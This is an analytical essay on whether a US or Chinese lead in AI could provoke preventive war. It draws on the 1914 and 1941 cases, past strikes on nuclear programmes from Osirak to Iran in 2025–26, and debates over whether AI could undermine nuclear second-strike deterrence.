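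The fear of 1917 most plausibly made German leaders willing to accept a risk of general war that they might otherwise have refused. It was probably not enough to cause the war. Moltke had reasoned in much the same way in 1912, yet Germany stayed at peace until the assassination in Sarajevo started a crisis.

### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets, which soon ended the oil sales, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile did the same. Japan's oil reserves would last about two years in peacetime and less in a major war. Japanese leaders could either give in to American demands or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. They expected that seizing the fields would also mean war with the United States.

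The naval balance gave Japan a second deadline. In 1940, Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70%. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941, but would be only 50% as strong by 1943 and 30% by 1944. Admiral Nagano, the naval chief of staff, told his colleagues in September 1941 that Japan still had a chance to win, but that "we are getting weaker. By contrast, the enemy is getting stronger."

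These estimates were fairly accurate, and Japanese leaders also had good evidence that they would lose a long war. In August 1941, a government institute of young officials and officers simulated such a war and concluded that Japan would be defeated. The leaders hoped to conquer South-East Asia quickly, fortify it, and wear the Americans down, but their plan depended on a guess that the United States would then accept a compromise. The attack on Pearl Harbor made a compromise much less likely, because it united the American public behind the war.

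This case does not fit power transition theory at all, because Japan was far from equal to the United States and the gap was growing. It does not fit the usual form of Copeland's theory well either, since Japan was not the dominant power. Levy calls it an important exception to the rule that weaker states avoid preventive war. Copeland explains it by economic fear, arguing that trade barriers raised during the Depression had convinced Japanese leaders that they could not rely on buying what they needed. Van Evera's theory of windows fits better, because Japan's chance to attack was fading while its vulnerability grew.

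The main rival explanation is that Japan created its own emergency. The United States imposed the embargo in response to Japanese expansion and wanted Japan to withdraw from China. Japan could probably have recovered its oil supply by agreeing, but the army refused to abandon a war in which so many people had already died, and no civilian leader was strong enough to overrule it. Psychology may also have played a part, since people tend to take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Levy cites Japan as a good example. Japan still had a preventive motive, but these factors explain why its leaders treated retreat as worse than a war that many of them expected to lose.

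Levy suggests that the United States may also have been acting preventively, pressuring Japan partly to stop an expanding rival from eroding America's global position. Measures short of war can therefore create the window that leads the other side to attack. American limits on chip sales to China carry some of this risk, but they are much less severe than the oil embargo, which would have brought the Japanese navy to a halt. China can still train capable models, and its economy and armed forces can function without the newest chips.

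### How an AI-driven shift would differ

The German and Japanese windows lasted two or three years. An AI-driven shift might be much faster, and the theories only partly cover this. National product, the measure Organski and Kugler used, would barely change in the seven months or so that separate the best American and Chinese models. Levy's account of sudden jumps in military strength fits better. He argues that leaders treat a fast shift as a sign of how large the rival's final advantage will be, and that it leaves them less time to rearm or find allies.

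But a rapid shift in power also leaves an attacker less time to prepare. Japan already had a powerful fleet when American oil sales ended, yet more than four months passed before it attacked Pearl Harbor. A government that recognised an AI breakthrough only after it had happened might have a strong motive to attack but no time to prepare. The risk of attack would be greater if the government had made plans in advance or could use cyberattacks.

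None of these theories covers private companies in much depth. The Russian army programme and the American naval expansion were government projects with published budgets and expected completion dates. With AI, the rising state's government may not know how far its own companies have got, which makes it harder to reassure a rival. The rival also has to guess whether that government will later take control of the companies. Levy notes that researchers have not established whether states fear technological breakthroughs more than growing armies or economies, so the historical record is little help in predicting how a government would react to a company's success.

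The largest difference from earlier power transitions is that leaders may doubt the shift is happening. German and Japanese planners could count divisions and ships, so they had little doubt that their enemies were growing stronger, though they were unsure how their enemies would use that strength. AI is much harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves.

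Doubt does not always restrain governments, however. A state that can hide its progress may be tempted to race ahead in secret, and a rival that knows this may attack on suspicion alone. Van Evera found that governments often imagine windows that do not exist, so such a suspicion may be wrong. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop a nuclear programme that Iraq had abandoned years before.

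## Attacks considered and carried out against nuclear programmes

The closest comparison to an attack on an AI programme is an attack on a nuclear one. A first bomb increases a state's power suddenly, rivals can often see it coming years ahead, and building one depends on a few large plants that aircraft can hit. Governments have also left good records of how they weighed such attacks, including many they decided against.

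### How often states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during a war. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway from 1942, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 are harder to classify, because they followed disputes over the weapons inspections that Iraq had accepted after the Gulf War. Only Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were surprise attacks on a country the attacker was not already fighting.

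Governments also planned or discussed many attacks that they never carried out. Fuhrmann's survey describes ten attacker-target pairs before 2000 in which this happened. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967, the Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa in the 1970s, and the United States considered bombing North Korea in 1994. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

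*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines all the attacks on nuclear programmes that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack, or consider it, if they had already fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had conflicting foreign policy interests. The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error. Other researchers got the same figure when they reran the analysis, but they used the same small set of cases.

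Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of international condemnation deterred attackers. This is surprising, because both come up repeatedly in the individual cases. Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta, and the likely military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from bombing North Korea. The finding may be partly because the data include attacks that governments only considered, so a government that planned an attack and then dropped it because of the likely consequences is still recorded as interested in attacking. The study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about how the United States or China would view retaliation by the other.

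### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had the bomb. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in this period, although military leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans did not like to think of themselves as striking first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was blunter. He wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later, the head of the Air War College told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites in a week. The State Department disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended the college's head.

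American intelligence on the Soviet programme was poor. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. A government that relied on this estimate to attack just before the Soviets had a bomb would have attacked years too late.

It is also unclear whether an earlier attack would have worked. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. President Truman also rejected preventive war on principle, and the Eisenhower administration formally ruled it out in its national security policy at the end of 1954, when the Soviet Union already had a growing nuclear arsenal.

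This history is mildly reassuring about the kind of war that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, one to preserve a monopoly on AGI. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever built and expected a hostile dictatorship to end it, but did not attack to preserve it. This is only one case, and American leaders might have chosen differently with more bombs and better maps.

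### The United States and China, 1960–1964

President Kennedy took the lead in considering an attack on China's nuclear programme. He thought that a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes an official who heard him wonder aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, was also attracted to using force.

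In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options against China's nuclear programme that ranged from propaganda to a tactical nuclear weapon, but General Curtis LeMay advised that open military force was unrealistic. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the result was escalation or a quick Chinese surrender. In July, President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September, Chiang Kai-shek's son proposed a commando raid from Taiwan. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as distant as Baotou without China shooting down their planes.

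American analysts misread their spy-plane and satellite photographs of China's nuclear plants. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' had. They mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor and thought that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from ready. But Lanzhou was producing bomb-grade uranium by January 1964, so a successful raid on Baotou would have left China's most important plant standing. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964, a day after CIA scientists were still expecting a test within six to eight months.

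Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most influential argument against an attack. In 1963 he concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the real balance of power in Asia. The United States could devastate China, while China could not reach the United States, so Chinese leaders would probably stay cautious. In April 1964 he added that an attack might miss unknown sites and would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

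George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that Johnson had played down the danger. He argued that a Chinese nuclear attack on two or three of the largest American cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar attack would hurt China, and that destroying the Chinese programme might discourage other countries from building bombs.

Lyndon Johnson, who was president by then, accepted his advisers' view on 15 September 1964 that it was better to let China test than to attack alone and unprovoked. He was campaigning for election as the peace candidate and wanted to avoid a war with China. Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador once more, but the ambassador already took a Chinese bomb for granted.

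Robert Johnson's prediction held up well. China did not use its new weapons as cover for attacking its neighbours, which Kennedy had feared it would do. In the bargaining model's terms, Johnson persuaded much of the government that the coming shift in power was small. Without his studies, the same evidence about Chinese nuclear plants might have led to a raid, which Burr and Richelson think would have done far more harm than good.

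### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

By 1969 the Soviet Union was threatening China. In March, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. China had carried out eight nuclear tests by then but had few means of delivering a bomb. The Soviet Union also knew more about the programme than the United States had in 1964, because Soviet experts had helped China with it until the two countries fell out.

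Soviet decision-making is much less well documented than American. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, later wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted a massive nuclear attack and that other officers opposed it. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to strike. The threats may have been meant mainly to scare China into negotiating over the border, and China agreed to talks that autumn. Soviet leaders also had good reasons for restraint. China might have fired back with whatever weapons survived, or fought a long war along one of the world's longest borders, and the Nixon administration had made clear that it did not want China crushed.

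### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful research, and it was under international inspection. Iraq never rebuilt it, so the raid ended Iraq's most obvious route to a plutonium bomb.

It is much less clear whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites articles by Richard Betts and Dan Reiter, who doubt that the raid was as successful as it seemed. Osirak was not well suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing any attempt. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium. By a common estimate, the staff working on nuclear weapons grew from about 400 to 7,000. In 1991 some Iraqi facilities escaped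 American bombing partly because the United States did not know about them. Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid, but nobody can say how much of that delay was due to the raid. Iraq is also the clearest case of an attack that drove a nuclear programme into hiding.

Syria is the strongest example in favour of attacking. In 2007 it was finishing a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb it. In a memoir passage quoted by Fuhrmann, Bush describes the mission as militarily easy but likely to cause "severe blowback". Israel carried out the attack alone in September, before the reactor had started running. Few leaders condemned the raid, and Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the site, and there is no public evidence that it ever built another reactor. The delay has lasted nineteen years so far, although a civil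 war that began in 2011 would have made a new reactor very hard to build anyway.

Israel needed to destroy only one building in each country. Fuhrmann points out that neither state was close to a bomb and that each depended on one main facility.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran had several important nuclear sites and had put some of them underground long before 2025. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 21 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *What happened during the 2025 Israel-Iran war?* (2026).

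The best public evidence on the delay is a set of leaked American intelligence estimates, reported in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. Analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months before the strikes, and in nine months to a year after them. The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. But inspectors could not account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and they believed about half was in tunnels at Isfahan.

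The strikes therefore seem to have added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. That time is counted from when Iran decides to build one, so the strikes did not necessarily delay an Iranian bomb by six months. American intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) think Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003.

The attack also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 they had still not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was, as Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites*. Iran has kept them out of nearly all its declared facilities since the strikes.

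On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. President Trump said Iran had begun to rebuild the programme he had declared "obliterated" eight months earlier. This time the attack led to a regional war. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran fired on Gulf states and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. By July the war had cost the United States $37.5 billion, according to Mother Jones' *The Iran deal that was always “about to happen”* (2026).

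After two months of this war, Iran was still estimated to need nine months to a year to build a bomb. American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets, and the remaining nuclear material was probably too deep for their bombs to reach. The true setback may be larger than the estimate suggests. David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists has made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. He agrees that bombs cannot destroy knowledge but argues that practical know-how can die with the people who have it.

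Months later, the attackers were still looking for a way to deal with Iran's nuclear programme. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was rushing to test weapons that may penetrate deeper than the bombs used in 2025. In July, American intelligence agencies judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Goel's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026) reports that in November Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over" but was still seeking a way to dismantle the nuclear programme.

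Iran was building nuclear facilities underground before the 2025 strikes. Fordow was inside a mountain when Western governments revealed it in 2009, and Iran began the site at Pickaxe Mountain after saboteurs damaged Natanz in 2020. Years of threats and sabotage probably encouraged this, much as Robert Johnson had expected of China.

### Attacks on states that already have nuclear weapons

No state appears to have openly used military force against a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime to stop a weapons programme. The nearest exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, but that was during the Gulf War, and the missiles came nowhere near the target.

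The claim is probably false if it includes sabotage. In 2015 Reuters reported that the United States had tried, about five years earlier, to infect North Korea's nuclear programme with a version of Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. North Korea had already tested its first bomb, in 2006. The attempt failed because the Americans could not get into the isolated network. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missile tests. These operations were much less risky than sabotage against China would be, because North Korea had only a small arsenal and no proven way to hit the American mainland. They still suggest that a nuclear arsenal deters bombing better than it deters cyberattacks.

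States have also had few occasions for an open attack of this kind. The main nuclear-armed targets Fuhrmann describes are the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, China in 1969 and Israel. The lack of such attacks on them is encouraging, but these cases are too few to establish a rule.

Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers is a borderline case. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from lorries deep inside Russia and hit aircraft at several bases. It claimed to have hit 41, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps half of those. The bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack on critical sites threatens its ability to retaliate. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

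A country without nuclear weapons can therefore damage part of a nuclear arsenal and survive. But Ukraine was already at war, and the same bombers had been firing conventional missiles at its cities. Ukraine was not trying to stop Russia from developing a new weapon, and its attack left Russia's land-based missiles and submarines untouched. A government at peace would risk far more by attacking a nuclear power than Ukraine did.

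### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI programmes have some of the features that made nuclear programmes tempting to attack. A rival may be about to become much more powerful, and some of the facilities it needs are large and easy to find. The United States also has all three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's reasons for alarm about China. The two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests conflict, and China is highly autocratic.

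In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast nuclear technology, which has visible infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, with AI, whose military and civilian uses are often identical. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture will not show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. American analysts could not tell which Chinese plant was making bomb material, although the plants were specialised buildings with only a few possible functions. Robert Johnson could compare arsenals and delivery systems, but nobody can do the same for an AI system that does not yet exist.

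Civilian use has not protected nuclear facilities very well. Osirak was attacked although it was officially a research reactor, and Iraq bombed the unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr as part of a campaign against economic targets. But neither country's economy depended on the reactor it lost. Businesses and public services depend on data centres, so an attack on them would be harder to present as a limited strike against a weapons programme.

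AI also develops much faster than nuclear programmes did. American intelligence had nearly four years between its first substantial estimates of the Chinese programme and China's first nuclear test, and it still got the date wrong. The best American and Chinese AI models are only about seven months apart, so leaders would have much less time for the kind of study that led Washington to decide against attacking China.

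Because AI advances quickly, a short delay can matter more than it would in the nuclear case. The six months gained by the 2025 strikes were of little value, because a bomb would be about as useful to Iran in 2028 as in 2027. In AI, six months is most of the gap between the leading countries. If the first country to reach some level of AI gains a lasting advantage, a government might accept serious risks to delay a rival by that long. If being first gives no lasting advantage, an attack would only postpone the problem, as it did with Iran.

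The nuclear record is least useful for judging how the United States and China would treat each other's arsenals. Israel could bomb Osirak and al-Kibar without fear of nuclear retaliation, and it had reason to hurry because Iraq or Syria would have been much more dangerous to attack once it had a bomb. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. Even before then, American officials were reluctant to attack it without Soviet cooperation, and today no third superpower's consent would make an attack on either country safe. A leader who ordered an open attack would have to believe either that the victim would not use nuclear weapons in response to losing its data centres, or that the victim's AI would soon make the attacker's nuclear weapons useless.

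## Whether leading in AI would overcome nuclear deterrence

A government would have its strongest reason to attack a nuclear power's AI programme if it believed that the AI would soon make everyone else's nuclear weapons useless. The country with that AI would have a decisive strategic advantage, because it could threaten any other country without fear of nuclear retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, treat nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI itself, as the key element of the race. If deterrence survives, neither the United States nor China could conquer the other without intolerable losses, even with an enormous lead in AI.

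### Secure second strike

A state has a secure second strike if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), two rivals both have this ability and know it. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), MAD arguably helped to keep the peace between nuclear powers in the twentieth century, and it led both superpowers to reduce the role of preemption in their war plans.

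In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that the destructive power of nuclear weapons changed international politics mainly because a state can use it on an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, and that people often misunderstand this. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power defended it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more of them.

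Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and it will probably bid high if its survival is at stake. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argued in an 80,000 Hours interview that the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that Russian leaders consider vital, even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's.

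### What a disarming attack would require

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear forces, probably within minutes, and stop whatever survived. Missile silos are the easiest part, since they do not move, although each needs almost a direct hit. The attacker would also have to do the following:

- Find every missile submarine at sea. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.
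- Find the mobile launchers. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on lorries, which can hide in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. In 1991 coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks. A survey for the US Air Force later found no firm proof that they had destroyed any, as opposed to decoys and ordinary lorries.
- Disable the command system before anyone can order the surviving forces to fire. This includes the early-warning network, because some states may launch their missiles before the attacker's warheads land.
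- Intercept the missiles that survive. Interceptors in orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are near a launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, puts the number needed to destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably at more than 1,600.

To destroy every target, the attacker needs to be nearly certain of destroying each one. If it has to destroy 100 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.95% chance on each target.

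Missile defence would help, but it would also have to be extremely good. If a strike destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, about the size of China's, 30 would survive. Defences that stopped 90% of those would still let three through on average. Failures are also not independent in practice, because a single mistake, such as failing to recognise one type of decoy, could spare a whole class of weapons.

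### How AI might make it possible

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI would overcome nuclear deterrence in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He expects AI to compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won with very few losses. Rendall and colleagues cite him among the writers who worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. The Gulf War is weak evidence that a technological lead can overcome nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

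In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish "subnuclear dominance", an overwhelming advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence in place, from a "strategic monopoly". They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems headed for a monopoly. A companion post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, concedes that such a monopoly probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction, which it calls "a high bar", but suggests that superintelligence could produce several weapons that could do this. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons might knock out command centres and nuclear weapons especially quickly.

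Pimpale (2026) makes a more concrete argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, that a disarming strike is physically possible but has always been too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford a large constellation of radar satellites to spot the wakes of submarines, lasers that can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them. It could also put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Very accurate missiles with small warheads might keep the death toll in the tens of thousands, which would make a first strike easier to contemplate.

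Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out a given amount of spending by the other. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so defence costs more than attack. Defence would become cheaper if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile.

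Even a tenfold reduction in costs is hard to get from Pimpale's figures. Research, development and overheads make up about 50–70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so if AI eliminated them entirely, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper components and manufacturing. Pimpale has some evidence that components could become much cheaper. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing can cost over $100,000, mostly because of research and testing, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A large fall in costs is plausible, but his evidence does not show that missile defence would become cheap enough to defeat a rival that kept adding missiles.

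### Why an attack would still be a gamble

Fearon accepts that AI could improve a disarming strike's odds of success, but he doubts that it could make them good enough, partly because no state can rehearse the strike against the real target. The attack would consist of thousands of uncertain steps, and even a superintelligent system would lack the data to estimate the strike's chance of success.

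A state can test parts of the plan, however. In 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine for 44 days. A navy that followed every enemy submarine for years would have good evidence that it could find them in peacetime. It still would not know how their captains would behave in a war, or whether it could destroy them all at the same moment.

Randomisation protects the defender against prediction. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes, no AI, however capable, can predict the choice, because it lacks the necessary information. Submarine captains and missile crews could choose their movements the same way. Randomisation does not help a vehicle that the enemy can see continuously, so it works best together with concealment.

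States can also isolate their command systems from outside networks. Fearon thinks they already do this to a large extent and could do it more rigorously. For orders that have to travel by radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Isolation is not a complete defence, since Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. But a cyberattack would probably disable a command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim regained control.

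If AI threatened one kind of nuclear force, the defender could add others. It could build decoys or missiles that change course at random. It could also keep submarines in large lakes, where enemy submarines cannot follow, or hide bombs in the attacker's country. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defence. Some of these measures are also dangerous. For example, a government that found a foreign nuclear weapon hidden in one of its ports might well treat it as an act of war.

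### Whether computer science rules it out

Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist thinks results in theoretical computer science make it certain that AI could not solve the sensor-fusion problem in a disarming strike. Sensor fusion means combining readings from many sensors and working out which come from the same object.

Fearon does not say which results Geist relies on, but the standard result about matching sensor readings is that finding the best match between three or more sets of readings is NP-hard in general. If three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match their readings. NP-hardness means that a method whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size would also give such a method for a huge range of other problems. Nobody has found one for any of them,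 and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger assumption, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which gives a method that solves the problem in less than exponential time. The refutation does not affect arguments that rely only on NP-hardness, because a problem can take far too long to solve even if the time grows more slowly than exponentially. But it removes support for any claim that the attacker's computing needs must grow exponentially as the defender adds decoys.

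NP-hardness could not guarantee that a disarming strike would fail, because it concerns exact solutions in the worst cases, and an attacker needs only good approximations in the cases it faces. Geist's point about missing information is better. If a decoy and a real launcher give off the same signals, no computer can tell them apart, even if P equalled NP. The attacker would need a new kind of sensor, which AI might help to invent.

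Rendall and colleagues argue against Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. An AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives this objection some force, because computer scientists had used the hypothesis for about 25 years to judge which problems were infeasible. The limits Fearon cites from physics and missing information are more secure than an unproved conjecture, but his list of countermeasures includes only those that people have thought of so far.

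Fearon is probably right about AI systems that speed up existing kinds of military research, but it is much harder to be confident that he is right about a superintelligence that had done the equivalent of a century of weapons research while its rivals made no progress.

### How far deterrence could erode

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence without eliminating it. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Nikita Lalwani think AI is well suited to finding mobile launchers, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search. The defender could respond cheaply by putting netting over roads, building decoys or driving its launchers faster. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites.

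Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would trust an AI system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, even if it seemed to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

They are more worried that AI could improve an attacker's abilities faster than other states can adapt, which would open a window of vulnerability. Other states would notice thousands of sensors in the ocean or a huge missile defence system in time to respond, but they might not notice that a rival had become much better at analysing images it already had.

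*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent, because China can use its own AI to improve its forces. It argues that Russia's position could slowly decay, because Russia has a far larger arsenal than China but little capacity to compete in AI, and that smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed. The post therefore regards nuclear weapons mainly as a way to buy time, which helps only states that can use the time to catch up.

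This distinction makes sense, and it is fairly reassuring about the United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead in AI. It also means that a race between them might frighten Russia more than it would frighten either of them.

### Advantages short of disarming a rival

An AI leader might gain a great deal without disabling its rival's nuclear weapons. Rapid economic growth would let it buy more weapons, support more allies and offer other countries better deals. But Fearon points out that having a larger economy does not make it safe to invade a nuclear state, as North Korea shows. Economic decline can threaten a regime even without an invasion. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, partly because its economy could not support its rivalry with the United States. Its political problems probably mattered at least as much, and they took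 decades to develop. A government falling behind in AI could reasonably fear the same fate, but it would usually have time to try something less dangerous than a preventive attack.

Conventional superiority would matter sooner. Better targeting, drones and cyber operations could let the leader win a war over territory that its rival cared about but would not start a nuclear war to keep. Taiwan is the obvious danger, because it is hard to know in advance whether either side would tolerate losing there. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, since attacking troops have to cross open ground. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that an army using advanced AI would lose equipment fast in a war with another strong power, so factory output would limit what it could achieve.

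Cyberattacks could seriously damage an economy and make military operations harder to coordinate. Weisiger notes that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, but its attacks have not disabled Ukrainian society. AI could make such attacks much more effective, though it would also help defenders find and repair their weaknesses. Even a very successful cyberattack would leave the victim with nuclear weapons and a strong motive to retaliate, so cyberattacks are more useful for weakening a nuclear state than for conquering it.

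Information control is the hardest of these advantages to assess. If AI could persuade almost anyone of anything, the leading state could overthrow a nuclear state's government or convince it not to retaliate, so its missiles would not protect it. Fearon considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division. Weisiger thinks that people who suspect foreign AI propaganda may become more nationalistic. Division could still frighten a government that depends on controlling information, as China's does. For such a government, information control may be the most threatening advantage short of a disarming strike, because it endangers the regime even if the country is safe from invasion.

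### How long a lead would last

The leader can exploit these advantages only while its lead lasts. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the main reason to expect a large first-mover advantage: once AI automates AI research, even a small lead could widen quickly. The leader's systems would improve themselves faster than the follower's, and the follower might never catch up.

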